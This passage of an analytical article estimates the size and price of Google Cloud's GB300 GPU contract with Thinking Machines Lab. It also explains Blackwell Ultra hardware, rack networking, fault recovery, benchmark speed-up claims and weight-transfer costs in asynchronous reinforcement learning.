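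### Why the hourly price is uncertain

Other large contracts imply prices well outside the $4 to $5 range. If SemiAnalysis' ratio of megawatts to GPUs applies to IREN's 200 megawatts in Texas, Microsoft gets about 96,000 GPUs. Microsoft's $9.7 billion over five years then comes to $2.30 per GPU per hour. At that price, $9 billion would rent nearly 90,000 GPUs for five years, more than twice as many as at $5.00. The price would be higher if IREN installs fewer GPUs than the power supply allows.

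Thinking Machines Lab probably couldn't get a price as low as Microsoft's. Microsoft is a much safer customer than a startup, and it signed before the worst of the shortage. According to SemiAnalysis, the price of a one-year contract for the H100, an older Nvidia GPU, rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour between October 2025 and March 2026. SemiAnalysis also estimates that a GB300 GPU costs the largest cloud companies $2.31 an hour to own. If Google Cloud's own costs are close to that estimate, it would have made almost nothing on the GPUs at Microsoft's price.

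Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for access to roughly 325,000 GPUs, according to Fortune (2026), which works out to $5.27 an hour for each GPU. Google itself agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, or $11.46 an hour for each. If Google Cloud charged Thinking Machines Lab $11.46 an hour, the April agreement would cover between 6,600 and 29,900 GPUs for three years.

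However, neither SpaceX contract is a reliable guide to the price of a GB300. The Colossus sites contain more than one generation of GPU, and Google's payments also cover processors, memory and related components, according to The Next Web. Google wanted the machines as "bridge capacity" to meet a surge in demand, so it may have accepted a higher price than a lab planning several years ahead would.

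The formula also holds only if every GPU arrives on the first day. If Google Cloud instead added machines steadily through the first year of a three-year contract and then kept the number level, the lab would pay for an average of five-sixths of the final number. The final cluster would therefore be a fifth larger than the table shows, or about 82,000 GPUs for $9 billion at $5.00 an hour. The number of GPUs would be lower if the reported value also includes storage and other services.

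GPU rental prices have since begun to fall. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for B300 and GB300 GPUs dropped by 10% in November 2026, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts, according to the Chinese financial news report *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (华尔街见闻, 2026). The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". At a 10% lower price, the same money would rent 11% more GPUs, but the lab would not benefit if it fixed its price in April.

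Elon Musk disputed that all computing was getting cheaper. According to 华尔街见闻, he said prices were falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs that did not need fast networks, while large, well-connected clusters were still becoming more expensive. SpaceX rents out large clusters, so he has an interest in that view. If he is right, the falling prices may not apply to the clusters in the table, which all have more than 9,000 GPUs.

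### The agreement beside the seed round and the Nvidia deal

The agreement would cost as much as the lab raised in its seed round if the price were $2 billion, and four and a half times as much if it were $9 billion, which is three-quarters of the lab's $12 billion valuation from July 2025. If the lab spread the payments evenly, it would pay about $670 million a year for $2 billion over three years, or $1.8 billion a year for $9 billion over five years, the rate Reflection agreed to pay SpaceX.

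Even so, the seed money could not have covered the larger sums for long, and the lab also had to pay for salaries and other research. A supplier might also have wanted much of the money early. SemiAnalysis reported that some smaller customers were agreeing to pay more than 20% in advance to get contracts of over four years. A fifth of $9 billion would be $1.8 billion, nearly the whole seed round. Unless Nvidia's undisclosed investment was very large, a contract near the top of the range would have depended on the lab raising more money or earning much more from customers. A contract in the lower half of the range, or one that lets the lab commit to the spending in stages, is therefore somewhat more plausible.

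The March agreement with Nvidia was for far more computing. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) described a gigawatt as a threshold that only the largest AI labs had approached. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB300 GPU uses 2.12 kilowatts, including its share of the processors, network equipment and cooling. The three-year and five-year clusters in the table would need 19 to 180 megawatts, or 2% to 18% of a gigawatt. The difference in computing power is probably larger than the difference in electricity use, since the March deal is for a newer generation of chips.

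Comparing the two deals in dollars would be less informative, because the estimate of around $50 billion for a gigawatt is for a site its owner can keep using for years, while rent covers use only for the length of the contract.

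## How the GB300 machines and Google's services work

The hourly prices above are for one Blackwell Ultra GPU, but training a large model usually takes many racks of them. Google connects the racks with its own network and manages them with its own software.

### The Blackwell Ultra GPU

Blackwell Ultra is two pieces of silicon that work as a single chip. According to NVIDIA, the chip has 288 gigabytes of memory and can read it at 8 terabytes a second. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, about half of that, so it fits on one chip. NVIDIA used this capacity in November 2025 in MLPerf, a set of industry benchmarks run by the consortium MLCommons. NVIDIA fine-tuned a 70-billion-weight model with LoRA and kept the whole model on each GPU, so the GPUs didn't have to exchange pieces of it.

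The chip's arithmetic speed depends on how many bits the program uses for each number. It can do 15 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers and 5 quadrillion on 8-bit numbers. At 16 bits the speed is about 2.5 quadrillion, judging by Nvidia's published rack totals. At the 64 bits common in scientific simulation, it falls to 1.4 trillion, about ten thousand times slower than at 4 bits. Nvidia also advertises higher "sparse" speeds, which the chip reaches only if many of the numbers are zeros, arranged in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them.

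Four bits can represent only 16 values, which is very coarse for a model's weights. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, partly makes up for this by giving each group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, which brings the storage to 4.5 bits per number. Nvidia reports that accuracy is often within about 1% of the 8-bit result. Training is more sensitive to small errors than inference, because they can build up over many steps. In its November 2025 benchmark runs, Nvidia switched back to 8-bit numbers for the last few steps to recover accuracy.

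| | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell | Blackwell Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB | 192 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory speed | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| 8-bit operations per second | 2 quadrillion | 5 quadrillion | 5 quadrillion |
| 4-bit operations per second | no 4-bit mode | 10 quadrillion | 15 quadrillion |
| Link to other GPUs | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Maximum power | 700 W | 1,200 W | 1,400 W |

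Blackwell Ultra has 50% more memory than the Blackwell chip before it, is 50% faster on 4-bit numbers, and calculates exponentials about twice as fast, which helps with the attention layers. It is no faster on 8-bit numbers and reads its memory at the same speed. A lab that trains in 8 bits therefore gains much less from the upgrade than one that trains in 4 bits.

### The rack and the A4X Max machine

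A GB300 NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs and 36 Grace processors, which are Nvidia's general-purpose chips. The GPUs have 20 terabytes of memory and the Grace processors have another 17, and Nvidia's specifications list the total of 37 terabytes as "fast memory". Full training needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a model the size of the lab's Inkling, with 975 billion weights, would need 15.6 terabytes. One rack could just hold it, though training it there would take far too long. Holding it on H100s would take 195 of them.

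NVLink, Nvidia's system for connecting GPUs directly, runs through switches that link every GPU in the rack to every other. Each GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the rest, half in each direction. For 72 GPUs that adds up to 129.6 terabytes a second, which Nvidia rounds to 130. SiliconANGLE misprinted this as 130 terabits a second, which is one-eighth of the correct figure because a byte has eight bits.

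At full power, the GPUs alone in a rack draw about 100 kilowatts. SemiAnalysis estimates that the whole system draws 2.12 kilowatts per GPU, or about 153 kilowatts per rack. Nearly all of that power turns into heat inside one cabinet, which is why the rack needs liquid cooling. The power supply also has to handle sudden swings in demand, because the GPUs in a training job start and stop calculating at the same time. Nvidia's racks smooth these swings by storing some energy and deliberately burning some off.

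Each rack holds 18 A4X Max machines. Each machine has four GPUs, two 72-core Grace processors, 960 gigabytes of ordinary memory and about 12.9 terabytes of solid-state storage. Google Cloud lists 279 gigabytes of memory per GPU, slightly less than Nvidia's figure of 288.

The press release calls the A4X Max machines "VMs", or virtual machines, but Google Cloud's *Create an AI-optimized instance with A4X Max* describes them as "bare metal", which means that the customer has direct access to the physical server. On a virtual machine, a layer of Google's software sits between the customer's operating system and the hardware. The older A4X machines, built on Nvidia's GB200 racks, are virtual.

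### Why mixture-of-experts models benefit from 72 linked GPUs

A mixture-of-experts model has many small sub-networks, called experts, in most of its layers. For each token, a router picks only a few experts to use. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model with 671 billion weights, is a standard example in benchmarks. Engineers spread the experts over many GPUs, so in each layer a token's data has to travel to the GPUs with the chosen experts, and the results have to return.

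Suppose a GPU is training on 10,000 tokens, the router sends each one to eight experts, and the data for a token consists of 7,000 numbers of two bytes each. These proportions are close to DeepSeek-V3's. For one layer, the GPU has to send

$$10{,}000 \times 8 \times 14{,}000 \text{ bytes} = 1.12 \text{ gigabytes}$$

NVLink can send 900 gigabytes a second from each GPU, so this takes 1.2 milliseconds. The network between racks can send 100 gigabytes a second per GPU, so the same transfer would take 11 milliseconds. Each layer needs four such transfers per training step, two while the text passes through the model and two while the program traces the error back. With 60 layers, the transfers add up to 0.3 seconds over NVLink or 2.7 seconds over the network.

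NVIDIA reports that each GB300 GPU trains DeepSeek-V3 at 6,338 tokens a second, so 10,000 tokens take about 1.6 seconds. Software can run 0.3 seconds of transfers while the GPU calculates, but 2.7 seconds of transfers would outlast the calculation and leave the GPU idle for much of the time. The real difference is smaller, because engineers can shrink the data to 8-bit numbers and arrange the experts so that most transfers stay within a rack. That arrangement is only possible if the rack can hold a full set of experts.

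A large group also helps with inference. A Blackwell Ultra GPU can do 625 operations on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Each token needs two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, so the GPU has to use each weight it reads for about 310 tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy. If the router picks eight of 256 experts, an expert receives one token in 32, so the whole group has to process about 10,000 tokens at once.

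While a model is writing answers, each conversation supplies one token at a time. A group of eight GPUs would need 1,250 conversations per GPU to reach 10,000 tokens, and a group of 72 would need only 139. Each GPU in the larger group also has more memory left for the records of those conversations. In 8-bit form, DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 84 gigabytes per GPU when spread evenly over eight GPUs, but only about 9 when spread over 72.

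### The network between racks

The 100 gigabytes a second in this example comes from Nvidia's ConnectX-8 network cards, which provide 800 gigabits a second for each GPU and 3,200 for each A4X Max machine, twice as much as on the GB200 machines. Google's Titanium cards carry the machine's other traffic, such as traffic to storage, at up to 400 gigabits a second.

The ConnectX cards use RoCE ("RDMA over Converged Ethernet"), which lets a network card write directly into the memory of a GPU on another machine. On an ordinary network, the operating system handles data at both ends, and the processors copy it from one part of memory to another. RoCE skips this copying, so the processors don't delay the data.

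Google's network is also "rail-aligned". The first network connection on every machine goes to one set of switches, the second to another set, and so on. Each set forms a rail. The A4X Max has eight rails, two per GPU, at 400 gigabits a second each. In training, GPUs in the same position on different machines often hold the same part of the model and have to average their gradients after every step. If they share a rail, the data passes through fewer switches. When the first GPU on one machine needs to send data to the third GPU on another, it can first send it over NVLink to the third GPU on its own machine, which then forwards it over its own rail.

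Jupiter, Google's data-center network, connects the racks. In *Expanding our NVIDIA partnership*, Lohmeyer (2025) wrote that A4X Max clusters can grow to tens of thousands of GPUs, twice the size of the GB200 clusters. He described them as "non-blocking", meaning half of the GPUs can send data to the other half at full speed at once. In the April press release, Google Cloud credited Jupiter with fast weight transfers in the lab's reinforcement learning.

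Mixture-of-experts models strain such a network because their traffic comes in bursts. A standard Ethernet network assigns each stream of data to one path, so two large streams can end up on the same link while other links stay empty. Many GPUs may also send data to a popular expert at the same moment. Nvidia's Spectrum-X Ethernet system spreads individual packets over all available paths and slows senders before a link overflows. Several of the best public results for GB300 racks come from racks connected by Spectrum-X or by InfiniBand, another Nvidia network, so they don't show how well the racks perform on Google's network.

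Google entered the June 2026 round of MLPerf with DeepSeek-V3. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), Google claimed "superb computational efficiency" across several racks connected by RoCE, but gave no training times. CoreWeave, a rival cloud company, reported training the model to the required quality in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GB300 GPUs and in 2.02 minutes on 8,192. CoreWeave called this near-linear scaling, but four times as many GPUs made training only 2.7 times faster. Some of the shortfall may come from the larger, less efficient batches that the bigger cluster needs, rather than from the network.

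### Faults and the software that handles them

In a training job, all the GPUs work in step, so one broken GPU or cable can stop thousands of others. Even a very low failure rate for each part can cause trouble. According to *MCCL* (2026), if each network link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure within half an hour. Five years is 43,800 hours, and dividing by 100,000 links gives 26 minutes.

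Measured rates are more useful than this kind of estimate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. GPU memory was the largest cause in the published part of the breakdown, at 23%.

The smallest three-year cluster in the earlier table of contract sizes, with 15,200 GPUs, would consist of 3,800 A4X Max machines. At the same rate per server, a job that used all of them would stop

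$$3.8 \times 2.3 \approx 8.7 \text{ times a day}$$

or about once every 2 hours and 45 minutes. With 68,500 GPUs, the job would stop about every 37 minutes. These rates could be too high by a factor of two. If the servers in the study had eight GPUs each, as most servers of that generation do, and faults depend on the number of GPUs, then a four-GPU machine should fail half as often. On the other hand, GB300 racks are newer and pack more memory into each GPU, so they may have faults of their own.

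The cost of each stop depends on how quickly the job recovers. Training programs regularly save a checkpoint, a snapshot they can restart from. If the lab saved one every 30 minutes and needed 10 minutes to replace the faulty machine and restart, it would lose an average of 25 minutes per stop. At 8.7 stops a day, that adds up to more than three and a half hours, worth about $277,000 at $5.00 per GPU-hour. If it saved every 5 minutes and restarted in 3, it would lose 48 minutes a day, or $61,000. The job with 32,000 GPUs came close to the second case, with useful training 95–97% of the time.

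Google Kubernetes Engine and Cluster Director are meant to shorten these stops. When Kubernetes Engine assigns jobs, it can choose GPUs in the same rack for work that involves exchanging a lot of data, and pair each GPU with the network card that has the best connection to it. Cluster Director sets up the cluster, watches for faults and can restore a job without restarting it from scratch. Such software can use signals from the hardware to find faults. For example, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of 504 Blackwell GPUs over 55 days, relied mainly on the numbered error codes that Nvidia's GPU driver records.

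Cluster Director also looks for "stragglers", machines that still work but have become slow. A straggler can do more damage than a machine that breaks down completely, because the whole job slows to its speed and nobody may notice. *MCCL* cites an average duration of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by network congestion, and longer for some hardware faults.

Google also takes machines down for planned maintenance. It expects to do this no more than once every 90 days for an A4X Max machine, but does not guarantee that interval. It gives 90 days' notice, and the maintenance does not erase data on the machine's own drives.

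In Google Cloud's press release, Myle Ott, a founding researcher at Thinking Machines Lab, praised the automatic repairs and said the lab got "the reliability we demand". A customer's quote in a supplier's announcement is weak evidence, and neither company has published how often the lab's jobs stop.

### Records and storage

The lab keeps its large files in Cloud Storage, Google's general file store. Anywhere Cache holds copies of frequently used files on fast drives close to the GPUs, so the machines don't have to fetch them from farther away each time. The lab's own cache presumably uses the machines' built-in drives.

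These layers matter most when many machines need the same file. A single A4X Max machine would need at least 39 seconds to load a model the size of Inkling through its Titanium connection at full speed. If hundreds of machines requested the model at once, the file store could become the bottleneck. A machine with a copy on its own drives can restart after a fault without waiting for the file store.

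The Spanner database holds what the press release calls "transactional metadata", which here means records about files and jobs. Each change to these records either takes effect completely or doesn't happen at all. Google Cloud gave no examples, but Tinker would need to record which customer owns each LoRA add-on and which saved version is the latest. If a machine failed during a save, the record should still point to the old version or the new one, not a half-written file.

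### Did the lab's training and serving really become twice as fast?

Google Cloud's twofold figure compares the A4X Max with "prior generation GPUs". In June 2026, NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* repeated the claim. Neither company named the older GPU, the AI model, the type of job or the number of GPUs. They also didn't say whether the lab had changed its software or number format between the two tests.

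These details can change the result more than the hardware does. In the June 2026 MLPerf round, the server maker HPE cut a training job on one GB300 rack from 475 minutes to 50 by changing only the training settings. Within three months, NVIDIA used better software to train DeepSeek-V3 1.3 times faster on the same GB300 GPUs.

The older GPU could be from the Hopper generation, such as the H100, or the first Blackwell generation, as in the GB200. The published gains over Hopper are much larger than the lab's. NVIDIA reported in November 2025 that GB300 GPUs trained a Llama model with 405 billion weights more than 4 times as fast as the same number of Hopper GPUs, and did LoRA fine-tuning on one with 70 billion weights nearly 5 times as fast. NVIDIA found a gain of about 5 times per GPU for inference with DeepSeek-R1, although MLCommons had not verified the Hopper figures. Lohmeyer advertised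 a fourfold gain over Google's H100 machines in both training and serving.

The GB300's published gains over the GB200 are mostly smaller than the lab's. *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight*, by Mujtaba, lists the June 2026 times used to calculate the ratios.

| Job | GPUs | GB200, minutes | GB300, minutes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 33.4 | 27.6 | 1.21 |
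| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 | 7.84 | 5.54 | 1.42 |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 4,096 | 4.38 | 3.09 | 1.42 |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 8,192 | 3.34 | 2.02 | 1.65 |
| LoRA on Llama 2 70B | 8 | 7.86 | 5.61 | 1.40 |
| LoRA on Llama 2 70B | 16 | 5.35 | 4.51 | 1.19 |
| LoRA on Llama 2 70B | 32 | 2.85 | 2.47 | 1.15 |

The LoRA jobs resemble what Tinker's customers do, and none of them comes close to doubling in speed. Even the best ratio, at 8,192 GPUs, compares CoreWeave's GB300 cluster with Nvidia's own GB200 cluster, so the network and tuning differed as well as the chips. Some entries listed as GB200s may actually be B200s, the same generation of GPU in smaller servers, because one of Mujtaba's GB200 times for another model matches a result that CoreWeave got on B200s.

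Inference results are similar. NVIDIA measured up to 45% more DeepSeek-R1 output per GPU on the GB300 than on the GB200. In its documentation, Google predicts a 20–40% gain for large-scale inference with 4-bit numbers.

In one published comparison, Wccftech reported that the GB300 trained the large Llama model nearly twice as fast as the GB200 in the November 2025 round. However, the GB200 result appears to date from the previous round, before Nvidia adopted 4-bit training. On first-generation Blackwell GPUs, 4-bit training and other software improvements raised performance per GPU by 42% between the two rounds. Without that gain, the GB300 would be 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as the GB200. *MLPerf Training v5.1*, from another cloud company, Lambda, put the GB300's advantage at 27%.

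A doubling is therefore low for an upgrade from Hopper and high for one from the GB200. An upgrade from Hopper seems more likely. Nvidia's fourfold and fivefold gains depended partly on 4-bit numbers and heavy tuning, so a lab that ran its existing 8-bit code would miss much of the improvement. Blackwell Ultra's top speed in 8 bits is 2.5 times Hopper's, so a doubling in practice would be an ordinary result. A doubling over the GB200 is possible if the network had been slowing the lab's jobs, because the A4X Max has twice the bandwidth between racks. But it would be odd for the network to limit training and serving in the same way.

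If the comparison was with the H100, the lab may not have saved much money by switching. A one-year H100 contract cost $2.35 per GPU-hour in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, and a GB300 at the retail price of $5.00 costs 2.1 times as much. At that price, the lab would have paid slightly more for the same training but finished in half the time. At $4.03 an hour, it would have saved about 14%. To save a lot, it would have to adapt its code to the 4-bit format and come closer to the gains in Nvidia's benchmarks.

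## Why reinforcement learning needs fast transfer of weights

In ordinary training, the new weights stay on the GPUs that calculated them. Reinforcement learning usually uses one group of GPUs to generate the model's attempts and another to update the weights based on those attempts, so the new weights have to be sent to the first group after every update. Google Cloud called the weight transfers on its Jupiter network "near-instantaneous" but did not say how many seconds they take.

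### One cycle of reinforcement learning

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorHub*, divide the work into generating, scoring and training, after which the new weights go back to the start. For mathematics problems, the cycle goes like this:

1. Inference machines take a batch of problems and write several attempts at each, for instance 32.
2. A grader scores each attempt. For mathematics, a short program can compare the final answer with the correct one, and for code it can run tests.
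3. The training program subtracts the average score for the problem from each attempt's score. The result is called the advantage. If 8 of the 32 attempts are right and each scores 1, the average is 0.25, so a right attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. The training machines then adjust the weights to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.
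4. The training machines send the new weights to the inference machines, which start on the next batch.

Generation is usually the slowest step, because the model must write each attempt one token at a time, while the training machines can process all the tokens of a finished attempt at once. According to Ye and colleagues, generation can take more than 90% of the time. *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of up to 83.1% on reasoning tasks.

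Many developers therefore give most of their GPUs to generation. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two to three generation GPUs for each training GPU, and Fu, Gao and colleagues used three in *AReaL* (2025). But the best split depends on the model and the software. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues used 48 GPUs for generation and 80 for training in *PipelineRL* (2025).

### Waiting for the slowest attempt

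In a synchronous design, the inference machines finish the whole batch, then the training machines update the weights, and generation resumes only when the inference machines have received the new weights. Every attempt therefore comes from the current model, as the standard training methods assume.

However, one long attempt can hold up everything else. Sheng and colleagues found that in some mathematics and coding tasks, the longest 1% of attempts were at least ten times as long as the typical one. Suppose 99 attempts in 100 take one minute and the last takes ten. The average attempt takes 1.09 minutes, but the batch takes ten, so the machines use only about 11% of their capacity for writing attempts.

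The last attempt hardly speeds up when the others finish, because the GPU still has to read the weights from memory for every token. Buying more GPUs doesn't help much, because each one has fewer attempts to work on but still has to wait for the longest one to finish.

*WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) argues that a synchronous design causes relatively little waste when attempts are short and similar in length, as in training a chatbot's tone or its refusals. The paper describes the design as especially wasteful for agents that browse the web or repair software, because these also have to wait for other programs to respond.

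### Training on attempts from older weights

In an asynchronous design, the inference machines don't wait for a batch to finish. They start a new attempt whenever an old one ends, and the training machines update the weights whenever they have enough scored attempts. The weights may therefore change several times between an attempt's first token and its use in training.

Fu and colleagues tested this design on a cluster of 512 Nvidia H800 GPUs. They used 128 of the GPUs to train a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics in 14.8 hours. A synchronous version of their system took 41.0 hours, 2.77 times as long, and produced a model that scored almost the same. They estimated that verl, another synchronous system, took 33.6 hours, 2.3 times as long as their design. For a 32-billion-weight model on 384 GPUs, their design was 1.5 times as fast as verl.

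Piché and colleagues had the inference machines load new weights in the middle of an attempt. The machines pause briefly after each update and continue from the same token, so the later part of a long answer comes from a newer version of the model than the beginning. On 128 H100 GPUs, a 7-billion-weight model reached the same scores about twice as fast as with the conventional method. They estimated the conventional method's speed from smaller runs, so the comparison is less direct than that of Fu and colleagues.

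Researchers disagree about whether to change the model in the middle of an answer. Sheng and colleagues report that doing so slowed learning in their tests. It can also force the machines to recalculate their records of unfinished attempts, since the old weights produced them. Their system instead lets each inference machine finish its attempts with one set of weights and fetch the latest set when it is ready. It keeps copies of the weights in the memory of ordinary processors, and moves the last few long attempts onto a small number of GPUs so that the rest can start new ones. On clusters of up to 1,024 GPUs, it trained up to 5.48 times as fast as the other systems they tested.

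Fu and colleagues also interrupt attempts, and prove that an answer written by several versions of the model is equivalent to one written by a single, mixed model. The proof helps to justify the correction they apply to such answers, but it doesn't show that the model learns equally well from them. Interrupting attempts raised their generation speed by 12% to 17%. At least one developer has used the method for a large model. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes loading new weights during generation and discarding attempts that span too many versions.

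### Correcting for old attempts

Attempts from an older model are "off-policy", meaning they do not show what the current model would do. If the older model often used a method that the current one rarely uses, the batch contains too many examples of that method, and the training program adjusts the weights based on the wrong mix of attempts.

The usual remedy is importance weighting. The training program counts each token more or less heavily depending on how its probability has changed. Thinking Machines Lab used this form in its LoRA study:

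$$\text{objective} = \sum_t \frac{p_{\text{learner}}}{p_{\text{sampler}}} \, A_t$$

Here $p_{\text{sampler}}$ is the probability that the model gave token *t* when it wrote the attempt, $p_{\text{learner}}$ is the probability that the model in training gives it now, and $A_t$ is the advantage. Suppose the old model chose a token 20% of the time and the new one would choose it 10%. The old attempts contain that token twice as often as new ones would, so the program multiplies the token's effect by 0.5.

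The reasoning behind the ratio is short. For any quantity *f* that depends on an output *y*,

$$\sum_y p_{\text{sampler}}(y)\,\frac{p_{\text{learner}}(y)}{p_{\text{sampler}}(y)}\,f(y) = \sum_y p_{\text{learner}}(y)\,f(y)$$

The weighted average over the old model's outputs equals the plain average over the new model's outputs, as long as the old model had some chance of producing everything the new one produces. But importance weighting can't supply examples of a method that the old model never tried.

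The equation is exact for whole attempts, but their ratios are unstable because each is the product of the ratios for the attempt's tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has become just 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000, and that attempt would outweigh the rest of the batch. Weighting each token separately avoids this, but ignores how the probability of the preceding text has changed. Many systems also cap the ratio, and Piché and colleagues set the limit at 5. A cap makes the updates less noisy but introduces some bias, and *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) proposes capping a group of attempts together to reduce that bias.

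Fu and colleagues measured how much old attempts harm training. They trained the 1.5-billion-weight model with different limits on the age of the attempts, counted in training steps, and tested it on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Standard PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, keeps the updated model close to the one that produced the attempts, which works poorly once that older model is out of date. Their modified version keeps the updated model close to the latest one and uses an importance ratio to correct for the age of the attempts.

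| Oldest attempts allowed | Standard PPO, % correct | Modified PPO, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps (synchronous) | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| 1 step | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 4 steps | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 steps | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 steps | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

With the modified version, the model lost almost nothing from attempts up to eight steps old. Each score comes from a single training run, which may explain why standard PPO did worse at four steps than at eight. To enforce the limit, the system stops starting new attempts when too many are already waiting. It requires

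$$\left\lfloor \frac{N-1}{B} \right\rfloor \le i + \eta$$

where *N* is the total number of attempts so far, *B* is the number used in each training step, *i* is the model's version number and η is the age limit. With 512 attempts per step, a model at version 10 and a limit of 4, the system can start up to 7,680 attempts in total. The training machines have already used 5,120 of those, so at most five batches are waiting or in progress.

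Newer methods may be able to use older attempts. *COPC* (2026) reports that its correction still worked with attempts 64 steps old, and that training was 1.7 times as fast as with synchronous PPO. A developer can also avoid most of the problem if the system is fast enough. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes a system that limited attempts to ten updates old but never reached that limit, because its balance of training and inference GPUs kept the attempts recent.

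The inference machines keep using the previous weights until the new ones arrive, so slow transfers mean that more attempts come from outdated weights. A fast network therefore helps an asynchronous design even if no GPU is idle.

### When the same weights give different answers

Even a synchronous system can be off-policy, because training and inference software can calculate slightly different probabilities from identical weights. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab showed this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* in September 2025.

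The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. If it starts with 10<sup>20</sup>, adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup>, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on how many requests it is handling together, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

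The team asked a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, using settings that should always select the most likely token. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the team rewrote the GPU routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the number of requests, all 1,000 responses were identical.

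Next they changed the training software to match the inference software bit for bit, and compared three reinforcement learning runs on mathematics problems. With the ordinary software and no correction, the model's scores collapsed partway through. With importance weighting, training went smoothly, although the two sets of probabilities still differed slightly. With matching software, the probabilities were identical and training went smoothly without any correction.

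Exact matching slows generation. In a test on one GPU, the new routines took 42 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers, while the standard software took 26. Since generation already takes up most of the cycle, a lab may prefer importance weighting, which gave equally stable training in this test. However, the team had not put much effort into making the routines fast, and others have developed them further. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described building them into SGLang, a widely used inference program.

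Matching software removes only the rounding differences. To train strictly on the current model's attempts, the lab would also have to send new weights before each new batch, and every inference machine would have to wait for them. Slow transfers would waste the most machine time in that case.

### How long a transfer takes

At two bytes per weight, the lab's Inkling model takes up 1.95 terabytes. Over one GPU's 800-gigabit connection, which carries 100 gigabytes a second, sending the whole model takes

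$$\frac{1{,}950 \text{ gigabytes}}{100 \text{ gigabytes per second}} = 19.5 \text{ seconds}$$

If all 72 GPUs in a rack each send an equal share at the same time, the transfer takes 0.27 seconds. Both times assume full speed and no overheads.

The receiving machines can also set the pace. Jiang and colleagues give the shortest possible time as

$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{M}{B_T},\; \frac{M_v}{B_v}\right)$$

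where *M* is the size of the model, $B_T$ is the combined sending speed of the training machines, $M_v$ is the amount of data that one inference machine needs, and $B_v$ is the speed at which it can receive. If the lab spreads one copy of Inkling over a full rack of 72 inference GPUs, receiving takes 0.27 seconds, the same as sending. If it instead fits a copy onto every two A4X Max machines, which have eight GPUs between them, each GPU has to receive nine times as much and the transfer takes at least 2.4 seconds.

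With LoRA, the training machines only have to send the add-on. The table compares Inkling with Llama-3.1-8B and its add-ons, at two bytes per number:

| What the training machines send | Size | Time over one 800-gigabit connection |
|---|---|---|
| All of Inkling's weights | 1.95 terabytes | 19.5 seconds |
| All of Llama-3.1-8B's weights | 16 gigabytes | 0.16 seconds |
| Rank-256 add-on for Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 gigabytes | 0.014 seconds |
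| Rank-1 add-on for Llama-3.1-8B | 6 megabytes | 0.00006 seconds |

Even a LoRA add-on with 1% as many weights as Inkling would take only 0.2 seconds to send over one connection. Tinker's customers train with LoRA, so they gain little from the fast transfers that Google Cloud advertised. The lab gains much more if it uses reinforcement learning to change all the weights of a large model.

The gain also depends on how often the weights change. Ye and colleagues write that large systems typically update them every few minutes to few tens of minutes. If a cycle has five minutes of other work, a 20-second transfer takes up about 6% of the cycle and a 0.3-second transfer about 0.1%. With only one minute of other work, the shares are 25% and 0.5%. In a real training job, Jiang and colleagues saw GPUs waiting for weights for up to 27% of the running time.

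### How engineers have shortened the wait

The 20-second case is realistic. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites transfer times of 10 to 100 seconds in existing systems for models with around a trillion weights. According to the paper, these systems tended to collect all the weights on one training GPU and broadcast them from there. That GPU's connection then limits the whole transfer, however many other GPUs are available.

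Sending from every GPU at once is difficult because the training and inference machines divide up the model differently. Training takes more memory, so the training machines usually spread each copy of the model over more GPUs. Inference software may also rearrange the weights for speed or round them to 8 bits. The transfer therefore requires working out which piece of which matrix each machine needs and in what form.

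Licker and colleagues at the AI search company Perplexity calculate once, before training starts, which weights each training GPU will send to which inference GPUs. Each training GPU then writes its weights directly into the memory of those inference GPUs. The team sent Kimi K2's trillion weights from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs in about 1.2 seconds.

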